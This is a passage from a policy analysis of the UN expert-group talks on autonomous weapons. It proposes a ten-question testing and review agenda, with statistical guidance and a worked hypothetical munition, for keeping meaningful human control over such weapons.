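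In a 2020 working paper reprinted in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Brazil called human-machine interaction the cornerstone of the debate. It proposed events at which companies, scientists and military experts would examine system architecture, failure modes, hacking and false data, and then report to the GGE. The group's work in 2020 and 2021 ended without an agreed report. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021), one element the group considered would have had a commander or operator exercise judgement partly through "the required interaction between human and weapon system", but this wording left open how much interaction is required.

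Technical work now often takes place outside the formal sessions. UNODA's programme for 2026 includes a 50-minute briefing on procurement and four morning workshops in which delegates could apply the law to realistic scenarios. These events probably help participants, but attendance is voluntary and the group does not have to take up the results.

The effects on operators may be missing because governments regard them as a domestic matter. IHL mostly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and leaves an army's care for its own personnel largely to national law. There is no sign that any government opposed including the subject, so perhaps nobody proposed it.

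Skill loss is harder to dismiss as a personnel matter, because a veto is of little use if the person holding it can no longer recognise a tank. Acheson reports that a few observers at the GGE's online consultation in January 2026 wanted new training and technical support when AI systems change, which is the proposal that comes closest to addressing this.

Expert forums seem to have overlooked lost communication links because of a gap in the definition. It depends on what a weapon can do without intervention, so it makes little distinction between a weapon that always operates alone and one that does so only when an enemy jams its radio. The switch to operating alone is easy to miss. Armies also have reason to keep it secret, since an enemy who knows what a munition does under jamming knows how to defeat it.

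### Data and target profiles

Delegations spent much of September 2025 discussing target profiles, mainly to decide which weapons the definition covers. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, explains that delegations disagreed about the word "identify". Some took it to mean recognising an object that matches a profile, and others developing the profile itself. On the second reading, a weapon would have to develop its own target profile to count as autonomous, which would exclude most of the weapons under discussion. The ICRC proposed wording to prevent this. The debate protected the scope of the text, but delegations did not discuss what makes a profile good or bad.

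Secrecy is the obvious obstacle to rules on data, as Türkiye's refusal of any duty to share it suggests.

Joris and colleagues point to a different omission, the way data is collected. Most participants at the June meeting treated data as a neutral technical input, although military systems often use face recognition results and records of people's movements and calls that come from mass surveillance. The GGE's concern with bias does not cover this problem, because even a perfectly balanced data set could contain information that a government had no right to collect.

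One proposal for filling the gap is to build on rules for civilian AI, such as the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention. This would bring in duties for the companies that supply AI, which the June meeting largely ignored. But the act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the convention excludes national defence. The proposal also cites a 2024 General Assembly resolution that asks states not to use AI that cannot comply with human rights law, but the resolution covers only non-military AI. Governments deliberately excluded their armies from these rules and would have to agree to include them.

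### Decision-support systems

The GGE's text leaves out decision-support systems. This omission matters more because the General Assembly's process, which is meant to cover them, has not yet produced an agreed text on them. Joris and colleagues note that the United States and Israel, two of the most prominent users of military AI, did not take an active part in June, and neither did most of the large technology companies in the field. The states that reportedly used two such systems, Maven and Lavender, were therefore largely absent from the discussion.

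NATO's principles and the REAIM blueprint apply to decision-support software, but only in broad terms. An army could endorse both and still give an officer only 20 seconds to check a name.

### Records and weapons that target people

These two rows have little in them because governments disagreed about the topics, not because they overlooked them. Traceability was in the GGE's draft until the last days. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the final 15 hours and removed wording on "predictable and reliable" operation. The report cites anonymous sources, but it is consistent with Austria's complaint about last-minute changes.

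The view that governments should handle such matters themselves also had some influence. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegations on 3 September that he had reduced one paragraph to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He probably meant the paragraph on investigating incidents, which had a similar place in the December draft. A government that investigates its own strikes in secret has an obvious interest in keeping such matters internal.

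Some observers asked in January for an explicit ban on weapons that target people, and Stop Killer Robots held a side event in August on humanitarian and rights concerns about these weapons that the talks had not addressed. Campaigners could not always make their case where governments were looking for compromises. Varella reports that the expert group held two evening consultations without civil society during the March session.

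Similar disagreements had already arisen in the 2024 sessions. The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), a study of transcripts from those sessions, identified deadlocks over how to put human control into practice and over bias and risk. Under the consensus rule, a subject that delegates debate for days can be almost absent from the agreed text.

### The case for a narrow remit

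In den Bosch acknowledged in his 2025 briefing that other initiatives cover topics that the GGE does not discuss in detail or at all. He attributed this to the GGE's narrow mandate, the urgency of its task and its few meeting days. He also preferred a slower agreement that everyone supports to a quick one with little support from the states that matter most militarily.

The group was short of time, with only ten days of meetings a year. If each of the CCW's 128 parties spoke for three minutes on each of the 16 subjects in the table, one round would take about 102 hours, or 17 six-hour days. Even if only half the parties spoke, it would take up most of a year's meetings.

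The June 2026 meeting suggests that a broad remit can leave many questions unresolved. In three days it covered definitions, nuclear weapons, cyber operations and the gap between rich and poor armies, and Joris and colleagues write that more questions were open than closed at the end. The GGE, which had a narrower task, did at least agree on a text. Diplomats are also badly placed to set workload figures, which depend on the weapon and the mission and may be out of date within a few years.

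This defence works well for decision-support systems, which raise many questions of their own, but less well for workload and time to decide, which concern the weapons the GGE exists to discuss. The group also chose to spend some of its scarce time on whether to keep the word "lethal", which delegations have argued about for a decade. China, Russia, the United States and several others wanted to keep it. In September 2025 France warned that defining "identify" could lead to a similar dispute.

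A narrow remit also depends on another forum covering what the GGE leaves out, and no forum has clearly done so for some of the subjects in the table. Creating more forums might not help. Vestner and Cleobury warn that the existing ones already overlap and that states of all sizes struggle to take part in them properly. REAIM includes companies and engineers, but it excludes Russia and did not gain the support of the United States or China at its last summit. The CCW includes all the major military powers, and any of them can block a clause on how many weapons one soldier may supervise.

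## An assessment agenda for expert review

Governments could examine workload, decision time and lost communication links without first agreeing on a treaty. They would need questions that a test can answer, and would have to decide beforehand which answers should keep a weapon out of service. Published frameworks contain most of the questions. The British and American rules also specify who has to act, but leave officials to set the numerical limits.

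### What the published frameworks offer

Assaad and Hepworth (2025) compare military AI to an aircraft, which cannot fly without its designers, manufacturers, regulators, maintainers and pilots. They therefore argue for examining a system across its whole life. IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making Through the Lifecycle* (2024) also covers the whole life of a system, and sets out the technical considerations needed to meet legal requirements for autonomous systems in defence and to determine who is responsible for them.

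Other frameworks start from the risks or from the people affected. The American research organisation CNA (2021) collected 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. It grouped them into 13 categories to consider before handing a decision to a machine. A European Defence Agency case study, *TAID Annex 05 Human Factors*, examines a drone that can attack autonomously. It lists the operator, colleagues in the field, commanders and civilians among the people with a stake in the design.

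The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, binds the ministry's own staff. It covers everything from personnel software to weapons and separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. They must define the conditions in which a system will operate, involve its users in testing, and analyse which tasks fall to people and which to the machine in every mode. AI that applies force gets special attention. The riskiest projects need approval from the ministry's second permanent under-secretary or, exceptionally, from ministers.

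The American directive covers only weapons. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The U.S. Department of Defense also defines "failure" broadly to include human error, faulty human-machine interaction, jamming and enemy decoys, so a crew's approval of a false alarm counts as a system failure even if the software worked as designed.

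Neither the British nor the American rules set a maximum failure rate. The British rules require confidence to match the risk, and the American rules require the Pentagon's research chief to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" without stating any. The British ministry also describes its directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

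### Ten questions

The agenda below is a synthesis, and its last column shows where each question comes from. The measures, and the results that should stop fielding, are proposals that do not appear in either government's rules. The one exception is that the British rules already require staff to take a misbehaving system out of use.

| Question | Evidence and who holds it | Measure | Stop fielding if | Origin of the question |
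| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Requirement.** Does it cover what the weapon must spare? | Requirement and target profile (procurement office) | Share of protected cases, such as ambulances, with a test or a limit on use | A case that the lawyers listed has neither | US: risks to non-targets |
| **Data.** Did a separate team check the recogniser on fresh recordings? | Recordings, labels, error counts (manufacturer) | Error rate for each vehicle type and region | The buyer cannot see the data, or one type exceeds the limit | UK: separate verification data |
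| **Machine.** How often does it choose a wrong target unaided? | Trial records (test agency) | Highest failure rate that the trials cannot rule out | That rate exceeds the agreed limit | UK and US: realistic testing |
| **Crew.** Do operators catch its errors? | Trials with ordinary crews (test agency) | Share of machine errors caught | The share is lower than the safety argument assumes | UK: users in testing. US: judgement demonstrated before fielding |
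| **Time.** Can they do so fast enough? | Timings from the same trials (test agency) | Seconds available against seconds needed | Operators need more than they have | Synthesis |
| **Understanding.** Do they know what it will do next? | Paused simulator sessions (armed service) | Share who predict correctly, in each mode | Many cannot predict what it does without a link | US: clear division of actions. UK: every mode |
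| **Limits.** Does it keep to its area and time with the link cut? | Flight trials (test agency) | Share of flights inside the limits | Any breach remains unexplained | US: finish as intended, stop or ask |
| **Changes.** Is the version in use the one that passed? | Version records, repeat tests (manufacturer, unit) | Share of weapons with tested software | Units can change recognition without a repeat test | UK and US: tests after changes |
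| **Investigation.** Could an outsider reconstruct a strike? | Logs (armed service) | Share of trial strikes that an independent team can reconstruct | The log does not show what the operator saw | US: auditable technology |
| **Halting use.** Can the army stop every copy? | Monitoring plan, drill (armed service) | Hours from an error report until the last unit stops | The order does not reach every unit | UK: taking systems out of use |

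Some of these go well beyond current practice. The British rules, for example, state only that contracts "should consider" access to data and algorithms, so a buyer could comply without ever seeing the data labels.

### Measuring what operators can do

The share of machine errors that operators catch is probably the most useful number about a crew, but measuring it takes a lot of testing. If a trial contains 20 false alarms and operators reject 16, the share is 80 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent. Testers need roughly 250 false alarms to estimate the share to within five percentage points.

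False alarms also have to be as rare in the trial as they will be in use. If one alarm in 50 is false, a trial with 250 false alarms needs 12,500 alarms in total. At 15 seconds each, that is about 52 hours in a simulator. Twenty operators could finish in under three hours each, though some of that time should come at the end of a long shift.

The share of false alarms that operators must catch depends on how often the munition raises them and how many wrongful strikes the army will accept. If the munition raises one false alarm in every 20 flights and the army will accept one wrongful strike in 100, operators have to catch at least 80 per cent. If it raises one in 50, they need to catch only half. The army therefore has to write down in advance what share it is relying on operators to catch, and reviewers can compare that figure with the trial results.

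Time is easier to measure, but two mistakes would make the result look better than it is. Testers should start the clock when a usable picture appears on the screen, not when the weapon finds a match, and stop it at the last moment when a veto still works. They should also compare this window with the time in which 95 per cent of operators finish a proper check, because a window based on the average time may be too short for up to half of them. When the window is too short, reviewers should assume that the crew catches no errors, and ask whether the machine and the limits set before launch are safe enough without the crew's check.

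Testers can check whether operators can predict the weapon's behaviour by pausing a simulation at random and asking what the munition will do if nobody presses anything, or if the link drops now. They have to compare the score with guessing, because 60 per cent right is a poor result when there are only two possible answers. Puscas sets two conditions for an interface to give effective control, which are that people are adequately trained and that they can achieve their goals with it. This test partly covers both.

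### How much testing is enough

If a weapon has no failures in *n* independent trials, the statistical rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

If a weapon fails in a share *p* of trials, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The rule comes from finding the failure rate at which that chance is 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is over repeated tests. For example, a weapon that fails on average once in 100 trials would complete 300 trials without failure only about 5 per cent of the time.

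If one trial fails, testers need about 475 trials in total to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, and about 4,750 to rule out 1 in 1,000. The test can also reject weapons that meet the limit. A weapon that fails once in 200 flights has half the failure rate that a limit of 1 in 100 allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 flights without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, a manufacturer needs a failure rate of about 1 in 2,850.

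Reviewers have to ask whether an error rate is per vehicle or per flight. If a recogniser wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 1,000 and each flight passes over 40 civilian vehicles, almost 4 per cent of flights will raise a false alarm. Testers can't afford to destroy thousands of munitions. They can fly the sensor and software on a reusable aircraft instead, although this does not test the munition's dive.

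The calculation requires independent trials, a fixed failure rate and test conditions that resemble the weapon's use. Field conditions break all of these assumptions:

- **Repeated scenes.** If 3,000 pictures show the same 30 vehicles and the errors depend on the type of vehicle, testers have something closer to 30 trials than 3,000. The rule then allows a failure rate of up to 10 per cent across vehicle types.
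- **An enemy who chooses.** Random trials measure how often a weapon fails by chance. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools it will use the pattern every time, so 3,000 clean trials say little about decoys.
- **Changing software.** A new version starts again from zero, unless engineers can show that the change could not affect the result. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) includes repeatable behaviour and up-to-date evidence among the testing assumptions that AI agents challenge. It concerns command software, but a munition with monthly updates has the same problem.
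- **Second attempts.** A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 trials. If the army repeats the whole test five times without fixing the fault, the chance of at least one pass rises to 22 per cent.
- **Unnoticed failures.** A trial is clean only if somebody would have seen the failure. On a range, staff know what every vehicle is. At the front, nobody may ever learn what a munition hit, so 1,000 missions without a complaint are not 1,000 clean trials.

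The rule therefore works best as a lower limit on testing. Reviewers can conclude from too few trials that a claim lacks support, but even a very large number cannot guarantee performance somewhere else. The ICRC thought it essential to keep the July 2026 draft's clause on testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", and the variety of environments may well matter more than the number of trials. Reviewers would usually learn more from 300 flights in ten landscapes, with different vehicles in each, than from 3,000 over one range.

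### The agenda applied to one munition

In a hypothetical example, an army proposes to buy a loitering munition that hunts armoured vehicles for 30 minutes. One operator watches four munitions and has 12 seconds to veto each strike, but delays in the link and display take up two of those seconds. If jamming cuts the link, the munition continues to attack on its own. The army accepts at most one wrongful strike in 100 flights. On busy roads it expects one false alarm in 20 flights, so it relies on operators to catch 80 per cent of them to stay within its limit.

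| Question | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | Tests cover ambulances, but neither a test nor a limit covers crews who surrender | Fails |
| Data | The manufacturer refuses to release its labels | No answer |
| Machine | No wrong choice of target in 400 unaided flights | Passes, on that range |
| Crew | Operators caught 33 of 60 false alarms (55%) | Fails |
| Time | They have 10 seconds, and 95% of them finish a check within 14 | Fails |
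| Understanding | 11 of 12 knew that it strikes if they do nothing, but only 5 knew that it keeps attacking without a link | Fails |
| Limits | It disarmed on time and inside its area in all 300 flights with the link cut | Passes |
| Changes | Units can load new recognition software only after repeat tests | Passes |
| Investigation | An independent team reconstructed 19 of 20 strikes with a link and none of 20 without | Fails under jamming |
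| Halting use | The army has a plan but has never tried it | No answer |

The trials are weaker evidence for passing the machine than they appear. By the rule of three, 400 flights without a failure put the failure rate below 0.75 per cent, which meets the army's limit. But every flight passed over the same 25 civilian vehicles. If errors depend on the model of vehicle, the trials cannot rule out that the munition mistakes about one civilian model in eight for an armoured vehicle.

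The operator is supposed to make up for this on unfamiliar roads. If the crews caught 55 per cent of false alarms, they would let through about one wrongful strike in 44 flights, more than twice the rate the army accepts. Without a link, they would catch none of the false alarms and let through one wrongful strike in 20 flights.

The army should not field the munition in this form. It could give each operator one munition instead of four, and program the munition to hold its fire when the link fails. Suppose that in a second trial, with one munition each, 95 per cent of operators finish a check within 9 seconds and they catch 51 of 60 false alarms. They would then meet the time requirement. Catching 85 per cent of false alarms is promising, but with only 60 in the trial the true share could plausibly be as low as 73 per cent, so the result does not yet show that operators catch the 80 per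 cent the army relies on. Operators might also notice a crew surrendering, but that would need a separate test.

With these changes, the army needs four times as many operators, and an enemy with a jammer can stop the attack. The army might keep the mode without a link for places where it has good reason to believe there are no civilians. All three standards of control probably permit a similar munition over an empty valley, and the range trials support that use better than they support flights over a busy road. But surrender would still be a problem there, and investigators would still have no record.

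The two missing answers need different treatment. The army can spend a day drilling its plan for halting use. It can get the labels only if the manufacturer agrees, so it should treat the refusal as a failure, since any other response would reward suppliers for withholding data. Some questions cannot be answered before a war, such as how the recogniser will react to decoys the enemy has yet to invent. For those, the army can only limit where it uses the munition at first and watch for errors.

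Existing rules would catch some of the failures. British staff have to analyse every mode, including the one without a link, and American officials have to verify that operators can understand the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. But British staff can depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk, and the US deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. A senior official could therefore still field the munition, but would know from the completed table which questions it had failed.

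### Secrecy, unlike weapons and wartime delay

Governments will object that some of the answers would help an enemy. Parts of the assessment methods are also secret. According to *JSP 936*, a resource page for teams that develop military AI in Britain, the Ministry of Defence has not publicly released the second part of its rules, an ethical risk toolkit.

As with workload, secrecy can justify withholding the figures but not skipping the questions. Reviewers with security clearance can see everything, as they do in legal reviews. A government could publish the questions it asked, the number of trials and whether the reviewers were independent of the project, while keeping the failure conditions secret. Outsiders would still have to trust that the reviewers were honest. I doubt that this would be enough for a weapon that has already killed civilians.

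A second objection is that no standard can fit both a ship's gun and a drone that searches for vehicles to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that even the same term can mean different things for different weapons. The American directive already treats some weapons differently. It exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles.

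However, failing the same question can have different consequences for different weapons. A ship's crew with 4 seconds to act will fail the question on time. Under the agenda, the gun can still be allowed, but nobody may count the crew as a safeguard in those seconds. The gun's recognition, the decision to switch it to automatic and the clear sea around it have to make it safe enough without them. A munition over a town has no clear sea around it, so the same failure would normally rule it out.

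The objection about delay is harder to answer in a war, because an army that waits for a perfect test may lose soldiers the weapon would have saved. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force says it will not tolerate "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat is developing quickly.

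But some of the agenda can be done quickly. At 40 trial flights a day, 300 flights take just over a week, while 3,000 take two and a half months. Crews can train and be tested in simulators during the same week. Some paperwork can also be automated. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, describes a tool that produces and timestamps an updated safety record with every software patch, although a record is useful only if somebody has run the tests.

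An army that cannot wait could field the weapon after 300 flights, under tighter limits such as no use near roads, and continue testing. The approval should expire after a few months unless the army renews it on new evidence. The American waiver provision has no expiry date. Without one, a weapon that entered service in an emergency may remain in use on the evidence of its first week.

### A perfect operator or a human crew without the machine

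Some of the agenda may seem to hold machines to a stricter standard than people, since human crews also miss things and riflemen are not tested 3,000 times. Where AI replaces human decisions, UK Ministry of Defence staff may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before, and they may aim for performance that is "globally at least equivalent".

For the overall decision to field a weapon, I think reviewers should compare three arrangements in the same scenes: the crew without the machine, the machine alone, and the two together. Suppose these arrangements strike the wrong target in 3, 4 and 2 per cent of engagements respectively. Anyone who demanded a perfect operator would reject the combination and keep the crew alone, which strikes the wrong target more often.

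Such a comparison needs far more trials than the rule of three suggests, because testers have to detect a difference between two small rates. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling 2 per cent from 3 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance, they need about 3,800 engagements with each arrangement. Simulators make that many trials possible, but a few dozen are too few to support a manufacturer's claim that its weapon is "better than humans".

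If "globally" means on average, a weapon could pass by hitting far fewer civilian cars while hitting more ambulances. Reviewers should therefore compare errors for each kind of protected person or object, as well as the total. They should also compare the machine with a realistic human crew, one with the time, sensors and ordinary software it would have if the army did not buy the weapon.

Some questions on the list remain open even if a weapon compares favourably with a human crew. It may make fewer mistakes than the crew but leave no record of them, or its operator may have a veto that never works. The legal duty to take feasible precautions also still applies.

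### What the expert group could do in 2027 and 2028, and what only states can do

The GGE will spend the next two years on an instrument whose legal status remains open. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that the group will recommend whether the text should be binding. A list of questions would be useful in either case, because a treaty could require states to answer the questions and a declaration could encourage them to.

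The group could begin with definitions. If one army counts an error as caught when the operator presses the veto, and another only when the munition turns away, nobody can compare their figures. Delegations could agree on how to count errors, when to start timing and what counts as an ordinary crew, without disclosing anything about a real weapon.

They could then apply the agenda to an invented munition. Test engineers and psychologists would provide the data, and delegations would say which results they would accept. A government that defends a veto in general terms would have to say whether 55 per cent is enough. This seems to me a better use of a day than another debate about adjectives, and it fits the American proposal for technical subgroups. The exercise would show where delegations differ even if they did not agree on the passing marks.

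By 2028 the group could add two modest duties to its text. States would have to test each weapon with ordinary crews in every mode, including the one without a link, and report whether they had done so. A two-page form could cover the ten questions, the number of trials and the type of reviewer. Any state could block these duties. If one did, willing governments could adopt the form among themselves, much as Australia and others already compare their methods of legal review.

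The group cannot inspect a recogniser, order a manufacturer to release its labels or keep a weapon out of service. Only states can do these things, and they have to arrange most of them early. They have to secure access to data in the first contract and set the limit on wrongful strikes before the trials begin. If they set the limit afterwards, officials will be tempted to put it just above the rate measured in the trials.

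States also have to give someone the power to block a weapon project. Each major British defence organisation has now appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the AI principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers work inside the organisations whose projects they oversee, so for weapons an outside reviewer would be safer. In the United States, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that there is extensive guidance on human oversight, but that the process for buying software does not build this guidance into mandatory planning documents or review gates. The Pentagon could close this gap without any international agreement by requiring managers to show the results of a trial with ordinary crews before a weapon programme can pass its next review gate.
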